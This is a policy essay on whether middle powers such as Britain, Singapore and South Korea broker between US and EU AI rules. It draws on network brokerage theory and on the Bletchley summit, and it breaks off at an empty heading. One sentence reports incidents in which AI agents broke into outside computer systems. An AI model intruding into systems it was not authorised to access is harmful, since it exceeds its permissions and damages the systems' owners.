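# Middle powers as brokers between the United States and the European Union in AI governance

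## The American and European approaches to AI, and the countries between them

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through a single statute, the AI Act, which covers any company that sells into its market, and has a regulator that can fine the companies behind the largest models. The United States has no general federal AI law. The federal government relies on presidential orders and voluntary commitments, while a few states have passed binding laws. Most companies that build the most capable systems are American and sell in Europe, so the same model usually falls under both regimes.

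Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have offered to help close the gap between the American and European approaches to AI. They have close ties to both sides, and between them they have hosted summits, drafted codes and tested models to work toward common rules. Political scientists call such states middle powers, and call an actor a broker if it links two poorly connected parties and carries information, proposals or trust between them. Judging whether any middle power has brought the American and European rules closer together first requires knowing what those rules are.

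### The European Union: one law in stages

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission describes four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or decides on loans. Providers of these systems must assess risks, use good data, keep logs and arrange for human oversight before selling them. The third level requires only disclosure. People must be told that a chatbot is a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act adds no rules for the lowest level, which includes spam filters, video games and most other software.

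This scheme works for products with a known purpose, but less well for a model that can draft a letter, write code and answer medical questions, because nobody can say in advance which level it belongs to. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and on which other companies build their own systems. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

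Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

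These duties are worded in general terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that spells them out, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the law firm Arendt, the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved it on 1 August 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code as evidence that they comply with the Act, while the others have to show compliance in their own way. The news site Dataconomy reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code and Meta refused. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

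In 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply less than a week later. The European Commission justified delaying these rules on the grounds that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 deadline for technical standards, without which companies would not know what to build and inspectors would not know what to check. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release, the member states put more weight on competitiveness. With the amendments included, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs as follows.

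| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules; enforcement of the GPAI duties, the bans and the disclosure rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI-generated content |
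| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and border control (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys (originally August 2027) |

The Omnibus did not postpone the GPAI duties, which are the part of the Act that matters most to American developers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a department of the Commission, has been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's tone has been mild so far. One of its officials promised a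 "constructive dialogue" with providers in an interview with Tech Policy Press. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Campaigners were still urging it to move on to evaluations and fines, which suggests that enforcement had not yet gone beyond questions.

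### The United States: federal requests and state laws

American federal policy came closest to the European approach under President Biden. His Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 covered safety, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. It also required companies to tell the government about models trained using more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, credits the Biden administration with coordinating with the EU and finds that their aims converged somewhat in that period, centred on safety. Because the policy rested on an executive order, a later president could revoke it, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without an equivalent replacement.

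The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes AI as a race for global dominance and lists three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan has the federal government intervene in areas ranging from energy supply and chips to technical standards, so CERRE has some reason to reject the view that it is plain deregulation. The third pillar matters most to other governments. Washington wants allies to adopt American technology and standards and welcomes cooperation on those terms, but the plan does not call for the shared safety rules that another government might propose.

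In 2026 federal policy moved some way back towards safety, but through voluntary measures. An order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* treats this as a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) stresses how much the order was scaled back before signing, noting that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days and that the final text expressly rules out any licensing or preclearance. The two accounts are compatible, because the administration now wants to see models before the public does but companies can decline.

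On 29 September, after a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

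Binding American rules come from the states. California led with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill for fear of harming the industry. Since January 2026, the act has applied to frontier models, defined as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish whistleblowers.

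New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The first version resembled the bill that Newsom had vetoed, but CERRE observes that legislators then rewrote it to match California's law, apparently to spare companies two sets of rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, it has the same revenue threshold as California's law, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

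CERRE points out that California's definitions parallel those in the AI Act, with "foundation model" in place of GPAI model and "frontier model" in place of GPAI model with systemic risk. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, however, so the European rules reach more models. Californian law also addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and does not cover threats to fundamental rights. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of incident reporting which concludes that neither this term nor "critical safety incident" has a direct European counterpart. Colorado, the only state that had adopted something like the EU's high-risk rules, removed the risk management and impact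 assessment duties from its law in May 2026, before they had applied.

The state laws have also faced federal opposition. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge such laws, which alarmed California officials, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Six months later, states were still passing more AI rules than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but Congress has not enacted it. The elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January.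 Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive and see a chance of a federal standard and closer ties to Europe.

In December 2026, a large American developer with a new frontier model has legal duties to the European Commission and the California state government, but the US federal government only makes a request of it.

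### The direct line between Washington and Brussels

President Biden and the EU's leaders created the Trade and Technology Council, a bilateral forum, in June 2021. American cabinet members and European commissioners met there six times between September 2021 and April 2024. The council could not make law, and both sides insisted on keeping their freedom to regulate.

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's main product on AI was the joint roadmap of December 2022 on evaluation and measurement tools for trustworthy AI and risk management. Officials undertook to agree on terminology, work together in international standards bodies and jointly monitor emerging risks. They made the most progress on terminology. In May 2023 experts from both sides published a list of 65 terms, most of them with shared definitions, and they revised it in April 2024. At the council's last meeting, held that month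 in Leuven, Belgium, ministers also announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing advanced models. This groundwork was useful but modest, because two governments that define "bias" or "robustness" identically can still disagree on whether a company has to do anything about it.

No ministerial meeting followed in 2025. CERRE describes the new administration's change of course as a deliberate break with earlier international coordination, and Washington and Brussels have since discussed European digital rules mainly as a trade grievance. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations after the American elections, and that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening in Congress.

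With the Council gone, the tie between Washington and Brussels is weak, and a third government might fill the gap. Brussels can still deal directly with the American companies. The AI Office can demand documents from OpenAI or Google by law, so it does not need London or Tokyo to pass them on.

### Which countries are middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by military and economic strength, others by regional influence, behaviour in multilateral institutions or how a government describes itself. Writing on AI uses the term more narrowly. Chatham House, a London think tank, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development and governance. Schwab and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a middle power is home to no frontier developer,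 but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Their twenty jurisdictions include the EU, as well as Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which a list of rich economies would leave out.

A middle power here is a state, other than the United States and China, that cannot set the rules alone but has enough market, skill or diplomatic weight to affect them. The EU cannot be a broker because it is one of the two parties. Some states are hard to classify. The United Kingdom is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, but its owner is American. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral AI, and Schwab and colleagues keep both countries in their sample only because the estimated training compute of these companies' models is below California's threshold.

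Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea form the core of the group, because they have done most of what could count as brokerage. CERRE also treats the middle powers as a group, though it concedes that they are not all alike. It finds that they typically rely on soft law, meaning non-binding principles, codes and guidance, and have passed no new laws specific to AI. This is true of Britain, Singapore and Canada, whose AI bill lapsed in January 2025. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it has no penalties. South Korea is the exception, because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding and provides for fines.

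Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern across their twenty jurisdictions, where 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on the results. A middle power can therefore seldom offer Washington or Brussels a tested law to copy, but it can offer technical expertise, a draft text or a place to meet. It is also unclear whether these states should want to be brokers. CERRE advises the EU to work with them to build a "countermodel" to the American and Chinese approaches, and a government that joined would be siding with the EU.

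France and Germany each have the economy, research base and diplomatic reach of a middle power, and a seat in the G7. France has been the most vocal European advocate of technological independence, and President Emmanuel Macron, whose country hosted the AI summit of February 2025, has said that there is "no such thing as happy vassalage". But the AI Act binds both countries, and neither can offer Washington different terms for the European market. They exert their influence through the Council of the EU, where they vote on the law. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act, they joined Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead, a position not far from present American policy. The final Act included binding rules, but made a voluntary code the main way to comply with them. Had the three countries won, bargaining inside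 the EU, rather than a broker, would have brought European law closer to the American approach.

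## What brokerage means and how to recognise it

Political scientists borrowed the idea of the broker from sociologists, who used it to explain why some people in firms and markets do better than equally able colleagues. The sociological definition is precise enough to quantify, and the results suggest that a middle power may gain less from standing between Washington and Brussels than its diplomats hope. Scholars of diplomacy have more to offer on whether either side wants an agreement, which the calculations don't measure.

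### Structural holes

Ronald Burt, the sociologist who developed the theory, begins by observing that information circulates within a group before it reaches other groups. He calls the gap between two groups that have little contact a structural hole. A person with contacts on both sides learns early what each group is doing. *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* compares two people, Robert and James, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. James's contacts all belong to a single group. Robert also has strong ties to people in two other groups, and almost half of the indirect connections in the network run through him.

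Robert's position gives him control as well as information. He has a large say in whose interests prevail when his contacts meet, and he can present himself differently to each of them. Burt calls this figure the *tertius gaudens*, the third who benefits. He allows that the information such a broker passes on may be accurate, ambiguous or distorted. The broker also may not want the hole closed, because the advantage lasts only as long as the hole does. A government that brought American and European rules together would have less to offer either side afterwards.

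Burt stresses that people on either side of a structural hole may be well aware of each other but too absorbed in their own affairs to follow what the others do. This describes American and European regulators better than calling them strangers would.

The sociologist James Coleman held nearly the opposite view of which position is best. In a closed network, where everyone knows everyone, people notice bad behaviour and can punish it together, which makes it safer for members to trust one another. His example is the rotating credit association, whose members all pay into a pot and take turns to collect it. This depends on trust, because anyone who collected early could disappear. On Coleman's account, James is better off than Robert. Burt replies that brokerage creates the value, but that closure can be critical to realising it. Both points apply to governments. Officials will share test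 results on an unreleased model only with a state they trust, and states usually earn such trust inside a close circle of allies. But belonging to that circle can also make a state look like one side's envoy.

### Betweenness and constraint

Betweenness, a measure that Linton Freeman proposed in 1977, captures how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others. For an actor v it is

B(v) = Σ n(s, t; v) / n(s, t)

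where the sum runs over every pair of other actors s and t. The lower term, n(s, t), is the number of shortest paths between them, and the upper term is the number of those paths that pass through v. An actor who controls the only shortest path between two others scores 1 for that pair.

Burt's own measure, constraint, captures how far an actor's contacts are concentrated in one place or connected to each other. For an actor i it is

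C(i) = Σⱼ ( p(i, j) + Σₖ p(i, k) × p(k, j) )²

where p(i, j) is the share of i's ties that go to contact j. The second term inside the brackets adds the share that reaches j indirectly, through a third actor k. A low score means that the actor's contacts are numerous and separate, which leaves it free to play them off against each other. Burt multiplies the scores by 100 and reports an average of 27.9 across 841 observations of managers, or about 0.28 on the scale used here. An actor with only two contacts cannot score below 0.5.

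Suppose that Britain, Japan and Singapore each have equally strong ties to the United States and the EU, and that there are no other ties among the five. Three shortest paths then connect the United States to the EU, one through each middle power, so Britain's betweenness is 1/3. Half of Britain's ties go to the United States and half to the EU, which have no direct tie to each other, so Britain's constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

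If Washington and Brussels now open a direct line, the shortest path between them no longer passes through anyone, and Britain's betweenness falls to 0. Half of Britain's ties go straight to Washington, and a further share of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 reaches it through Brussels, because one of the EU's four ties goes to the United States. The same holds for Brussels, reached through Washington, so Britain's constraint rises to 2 × (1/2 + 1/8)², or about 0.78. The table adds two variations.

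| Network | Betweenness of each middle power | Constraint of each middle power |
|---|---|---|
| One middle power, no US-EU tie | 1 | 0.50 |
| Three middle powers, no US-EU tie | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Three middle powers with ties to one another, no US-EU tie | 1/3 | 0.74 |
| Three middle powers without ties to one another, plus a US-EU tie | 0 | 0.78 |

A broker has less influence when it has rivals. With ten middle powers in the same position, each would have a betweenness of 1/10, and a bloc that disliked one broker's terms could turn to another. Constraint does not measure this competition, because it is calculated only from an actor's own contacts and the links between them. A direct tie between the blocs is worse for the brokers than any number of rivals, because it removes the need for a go-between.

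The blocs are also better placed in this network than the states that hope to broker between them, as long as those states have no ties to one another. The three middle powers can then reach each other only through Washington or Brussels, which gives each bloc a betweenness of 1.5, compared with 1/3 for each middle power. If the middle powers deal with one another directly, each bloc's score drops to 0, while each middle power's stays at 1/3. On Burt's index, such ties register as a loss of freedom. Coleman would have counted them as a source of trust, and a foreign ministry might see them as the start of a coalition.

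The example leaves out several things that matter in diplomacy. Real ties vary in strength, and a weak direct tie may leave plenty of work for an intermediary. The example also omits companies. OpenAI and Google deal with both governments all the time, so each is a path between Washington and Brussels that doesn't pass through a third country.

The calculation's most serious omission is what the parties want. It assumes that information or proposals would flow if a path existed, but a government may understand the other side's position perfectly and still reject it. When American officials treat European digital rules as a trade grievance, a broker can relay every message accurately and change nothing. Brokers can help when the two sides misunderstand each other or lack a text to work from. When their interests conflict, they need someone who can offer rewards or threaten penalties, which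 few middle powers can do to either side.

### From networks to diplomacy

*Network Analysis for International Relations* (Hafner-Burton, Kahler and Montgomery, 2009) brought these tools to the study of states. Its example is a network of five countries that share seats in seven imaginary international organisations. France's ties have the greatest combined strength, 6 against China's 5, but they lead only to the United States and China. China has ties to all four other countries and is the only link between Iran and North Korea on one side and France and the United States on the other. All five indirect connections run through China, so its betweenness is 5, while every other country's is 0.

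In the example, France's power is access, which comes from strong ties to well-connected partners, and China's is the leverage of a broker. Hafner-Burton and colleagues add a third kind of power, the ability to leave, which depends on having good alternatives. A broker that presses its advantage too hard may drive its partners to leave. In AI policy, the United States can leave most easily because it hosts most of the leading developers and can pursue its aims through them.

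They also point out that a broker's power grows with the hostility between the two sides, but that a broker risks its reputation for honesty if it uses its power forcefully. An analysis of South Korea's cyber diplomacy from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that a broker has to be independent, or at least look independent, and that South Korea's reliance on American protection against North Korea weakens its claim.

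Hafner-Burton and colleagues warn other scholars that two states in the same organisation have a chance to talk but may not use it, and that a meeting of G8 leaders builds stronger ties than a meeting of mid-level officials in the African Groundnut Council. They also criticise many studies for assuming that a network position produces influence without showing how. Both warnings apply to AI summits, where lists of participants are easy to obtain and can easily be mistaken for evidence that states talked or gained influence.

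A broker's role also depends on which group it belongs to. Gould and Fernandez (1989) showed that once an analyst sorts actors into groups, there are five possible broker roles. The table uses the definitions in the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Brokerage* and adds examples from AI diplomacy.

| Role | Position of the broker | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | In the same group as both parties | Japan, linking the US and the EU inside the G7, where the EU also takes part |
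| Consultant | Outside the one group to which both parties belong | Singapore, linking the same two from outside the G7 |
| Gatekeeper | In the same group as the receiver | Germany, bringing an American proposal into the Council of the EU |
| Representative | In the same group as the sender | Germany, presenting an EU position in Washington |
| Liaison | In a different group from either party, and the parties in different groups from each other | Britain, if it, the US and the EU each count as a group |

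A country's role depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Japan is a coordinator if the G7 is one group and a liaison if the United States and the EU are separate blocs. Liaison is the role that matters most here, because the question is whether American and European rules have moved together. France and Germany belong to one of the two sides, so they can act only as gatekeepers or representatives in this setting.

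Goddard (2009), in *Brokering change*, argues that their position, rather than their attributes or interests, enables such actors to transform international politics. She adds that some networks are very stable, while others contain contradictions that give an ambitious actor an opening. The network measures miss this condition. She also names mobilisation, polarisation and yoking (joining groups that had been separate) as three mechanisms through which networks produce political change. Only yoking resembles what middle powers promise in AI policy. A state that rallied others behind a European "countermodel" to the American approach would be mobilising one side and could leave the two regimes further apart.

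### What middle powers do, and whether it works

*Relocating Middle Powers*, a 1993 book about Australia and Canada by Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, gives the best-known account of middle-power diplomacy. It defines middle powers by their behaviour instead of their size and distinguishes three roles. A catalyst supplies the idea and the political energy to start an initiative. A facilitator plans and hosts meetings, sets priorities and gathers a coalition. A manager builds the institutions and rules that keep the initiative going after the first enthusiasm fades. A state can play all three roles in turn, but a manager needs money and staff for years.

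A persistent objection to their definition is that it is circular, because it identifies middle powers by their middle-power diplomacy and defines that diplomacy as whatever middle powers do. In *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model*, Efstathopoulos (2018) tries to fix this by also requiring a middle power to show that it can secure the outcomes it seeks. He notes that governments have used the label to make their policies seem more influential than they were. The same requirement should apply to brokers, since the alternative is to accept a host government's description of its own summit.

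Jordaan (2003), in *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations*, is more sceptical about motives, arguing that middle powers stabilise and legitimise the existing order because they benefit from it, and that they don't try to change its foundations. A summit declaration that repeats what Washington or Brussels had already decided would fit his account. It might be useful to the stronger party, but the host would not have acted as a broker.

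Higgott (2026), who co-wrote the book, now doubts that its model fits the present. He writes that middle powers were never as internationalist or public-spirited as the model suggested, and he describes today's middle powers as pragmatic states that hedge between major powers, issue by issue. In his view, Washington expects its allies' support and has little patience when they propose alternative policies. That leaves a close American ally with less room to mediate than Australia or Canada had in the early 1990s.

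The closest precedent for brokerage across the Atlantic is a trade negotiation from that earlier period, the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986. The United States and the European Community fought over farm subsidies, and Australia led the Cairns Group, a coalition of agricultural exporters from several continents. *Middle power leadership and coalition building* (Higgott and Cooper, 1990) treats the group as a case of weaker states trying to build international rules. *Australia and the Global Trade System* adds that the group was loose and informal at first, that Australian officials fought among themselves over policy, and that Australia also acted as an intermediary between the two hostile powers. Even so, the United States and the Community settled their main dispute over agriculture in bilateral talks at Blair House in Washington in November 1992. Australia and its partners had helped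 to keep agriculture on the agenda, but it is harder to say how much they shaped the terms, a difficulty that recurs in AI policy.

### Tran's theory of structural brokerage

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies the idea of brokerage directly to AI. She argues that even a developer with full access to a modern model often cannot explain why it produced a given output, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and documentation. Authority then shifts towards whoever runs these procedures. Rival powers that cannot verify each other's claims about AI may need a third state to certify and translate between them. Tran calls the candidates technological swing states, meaning countries with real technical capacity and no exclusive allegiance to either power. She describes three strategies, each with one case.

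South Korea is an example of delay and hedging, in which a state puts off commitments to keep its options open. In 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China, while its security depended on the United States. After Washington restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022 and 2023, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. The waivers gave Seoul time, but they depended on American goodwill, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

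Singapore practises selective alignment. It works with different partners on different subjects and offers certification and audit procedures designed to fit several regimes. Tran argues that this approach is easier for Singapore than it would be for South Korea, because a government can revise a software standard far more easily than a company can move a chip factory.

India's strategy is normative intermediation, which means changing how others define the problem. Tran credits India with using its 2023 G20 presidency to move the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and finds that this language carried over into later negotiations.

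The theory explains well why a middle power might want to position itself between two larger ones, but the evidence that this changes the larger powers' rules is weaker. The Korean waivers protected Korean companies and conveyed nothing between Washington and Beijing. India's success, as Tran describes it, was in the wording of international texts. Singapore comes closest to the role the theory describes. Tran reports that industry consortia adopted its governance framework as a template, but she does not trace any change in American or Chinese rules to it.

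Tran selected three cases, calls the work an initial exploration, and expressly does not offer a full causal theory. None of the cases is a state that tried to act as a broker and failed, so the sample cannot show what separates success from failure. The paper is about the rivalry between the United States and China, and Tran acknowledges that it gives too little attention to the EU and leaves out Canada.

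The argument applies only partly to the United States and the European Union. Washington and Brussels distrust each other much less, and the AI Office has legal powers over American developers, so it has less need for a third state to vouch for them. Hedging is of little help in judging whether two sets of rules are converging. Selective alignment is the most useful of the three ideas for this case, because a company that sells in both markets has a practical reason to want one procedure that satisfies both regulators.

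### Three kinds of work and four kinds of convergence

Governments and commentators use "bridge-building" for several activities, some much harder than others. Convening means bringing the parties together, usually with some control over the agenda and guest list. Translating means restating one side's requirements in terms the other side already uses, as Singapore does when it matches its testing tools to foreign frameworks. Mediating means proposing terms and persuading each side to give something up.

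Each activity leaves different evidence. The declaration and photograph from a conference show that the guests attended. A translation matters only if companies or regulators use it, so the evidence is whether they do. If the drafts are available, a mediator's influence should be visible in how the final text differs from the parties' opening positions. A good host may still achieve more than a poor mediator, since officials who meet at a summit sometimes reach agreements that nobody had planned.

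Convergence also has to be broken down, because two regimes can become more alike in one respect while they drift apart in another.

- Vocabulary converges when both sides define terms such as "risk" or "robustness" in the same way. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council achieved some of this without any broker.
- Method converges when both sides test models in similar ways and can compare the results. Two testing bodies may agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking even if only one of their governments acts on the answer.
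- Company practice converges when a developer follows the same procedures on both sides of the Atlantic, for instance by writing one safety framework for all its regulators.
- Law converges when binding duties, thresholds or penalties become more alike.

These forms of convergence need not happen in order. Company practice can converge while the laws stay far apart, because a firm may find it cheaper to follow the stricter rule everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Agreement on vocabulary is usually the easiest to reach and a change in binding law the hardest. Either side can also move toward the other. The EU moved somewhat closer to the American position when it postponed its high-risk rules in 2026.

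### Five tests for a broker

A claim that a middle power has brought the American and European regimes closer together should meet five tests.

1. There was a real gap between the blocs. They must have disagreed on the matter, or lacked a working channel for it, at the time the middle power acted. This is harder to show for the years up to April 2024, when ministers from both sides still met in the Trade and Technology Council. A gap in one field can coexist with close contact in another, so the test applies to the particular rule or method at issue.

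2. The middle power had access to both sides. A seat at the same summit is weak evidence. Regular dealings with the officials who write the rules, or a formal role in drafting a shared text, count for more. Each side must also regard the broker as something other than the opponent's spokesman, which is a hurdle for close allies of the United States.

3. Something passed across. It may be a draft clause, a testing method, a set of results or a promise, but it has to be traceable, ideally through dated documents that show it on one side first, then with the broker, then on the other side. Resemblance alone does not suffice, because both blocs may have taken the idea from an older text such as the OECD's AI principles of 2019.

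4. A bloc's rules or practice changed. A signature on a non-binding declaration does not meet this test unless a regulator, a testing body or a company then did something differently, and it matters which of the four kinds of convergence the change belongs to. The test is somewhat unfair to brokers who stop two regimes from drifting further apart, since success of that sort leaves everything as it was. Such a claim needs evidence that one side was about to change course and held back.

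5. No other cause is likelier. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe international AI rules as a patchwork of overlapping arrangements with no central institution. They count 166 initiatives by international organisations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021, so almost any idea has several possible routes from one government to another. They also list the forces that may explain the results: the power of large states, shared interests, ideas, and non-state actors such as companies. New York's legislators needed no foreign government to suggest that they match their AI law to California's. If a company wanted a single rule for both markets, or an election or a serious accident had already changed a government's mind, a middle power that was active at the same moment may have had little to do with the outcome.

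## Britain and South Korea: the Bletchley and Seoul summits

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain had left the EU three years earlier and had no vote on the AI Act, but it had close ties to both Washington and Brussels. The government set out its objectives for the summit in September, and most of them concerned frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and what developers and governments should do about their risks.

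According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners. China was the most contested guest, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to include every leading AI power. The UK government (2023) named both the United States and China among the nations that reached agreement at the summit. The most visible division Britain was trying to bridge was therefore between China and the West, and few people in 2023 thought that Washington and Brussels needed a go-between.

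On the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers as participants, but not China. The governments promised to build up their own capacity to test models, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. However, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four major developers involved had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access to a model.

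### What the governments signed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, and New Zealand joined a year later. They accepted that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", acknowledging that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal systems. This let the United States and the EU sign the same declaration while they were writing quite different rules.

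The declaration asked developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but let them choose what form that openness took. Some participants wanted to go further, suggesting that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis, that developers might have to prove certain models safe before release, and that governments should test models during training. The chair's summary records these ideas as topics for future sessions.

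### Washington had already moved

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have their own staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report what their models could and could not do. The White House announced at the same time that it was drafting an executive order, which President Biden signed on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit began. The order required companies to hand over safety test results that the summit only encouraged them to share.

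The approaching summit may have sped up the signing, but it is very unlikely to have shaped the content, because the administration had started work well before Britain published its objectives.

Britain did ask the companies for one thing that Washington had not. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. The same seven companies that had gone to the White House in July did so on 27 October. That day, Britain also published a guide to what such policies should contain. It began with "responsible capability scaling", meaning that a developer decides in advance which safeguards it will need as its models grow more capable. Britain had taken this idea from the American company Anthropic and put it to the other six. Anthropic had published a policy of this type in September, according to the dated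 versions in *Published company policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks developers' safety policies.

### Bletchley's words in the AI Act

EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Two passages in the final law closely resemble the summit's declaration.

At Bletchley, governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, contains the same phrase in a list of risks that it attributes to "international approaches". Most of the rest of that list follows the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, published two days before the summit.

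The other passage is the definition of frontier models. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, they defined them as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Bletchley Declaration changed this to "match or exceed". Article 3(64) of the AI Act uses the same phrase to define the "high-impact capabilities" that bring a model under the systemic-risk rules. The EU seems to have adopted the American companies' definition with the British change.

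The only evidence for this is the wording. The negotiators may have made the same correction unprompted, since a rule limited to models that exceed the best existing ones would stop covering a model as soon as it became the best. The borrowed words also changed little for companies, because a recital creates no duties and in practice the EU relies on its threshold for training compute. The two sides now describe the most advanced models in similar terms, but the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's.

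### The scientific report

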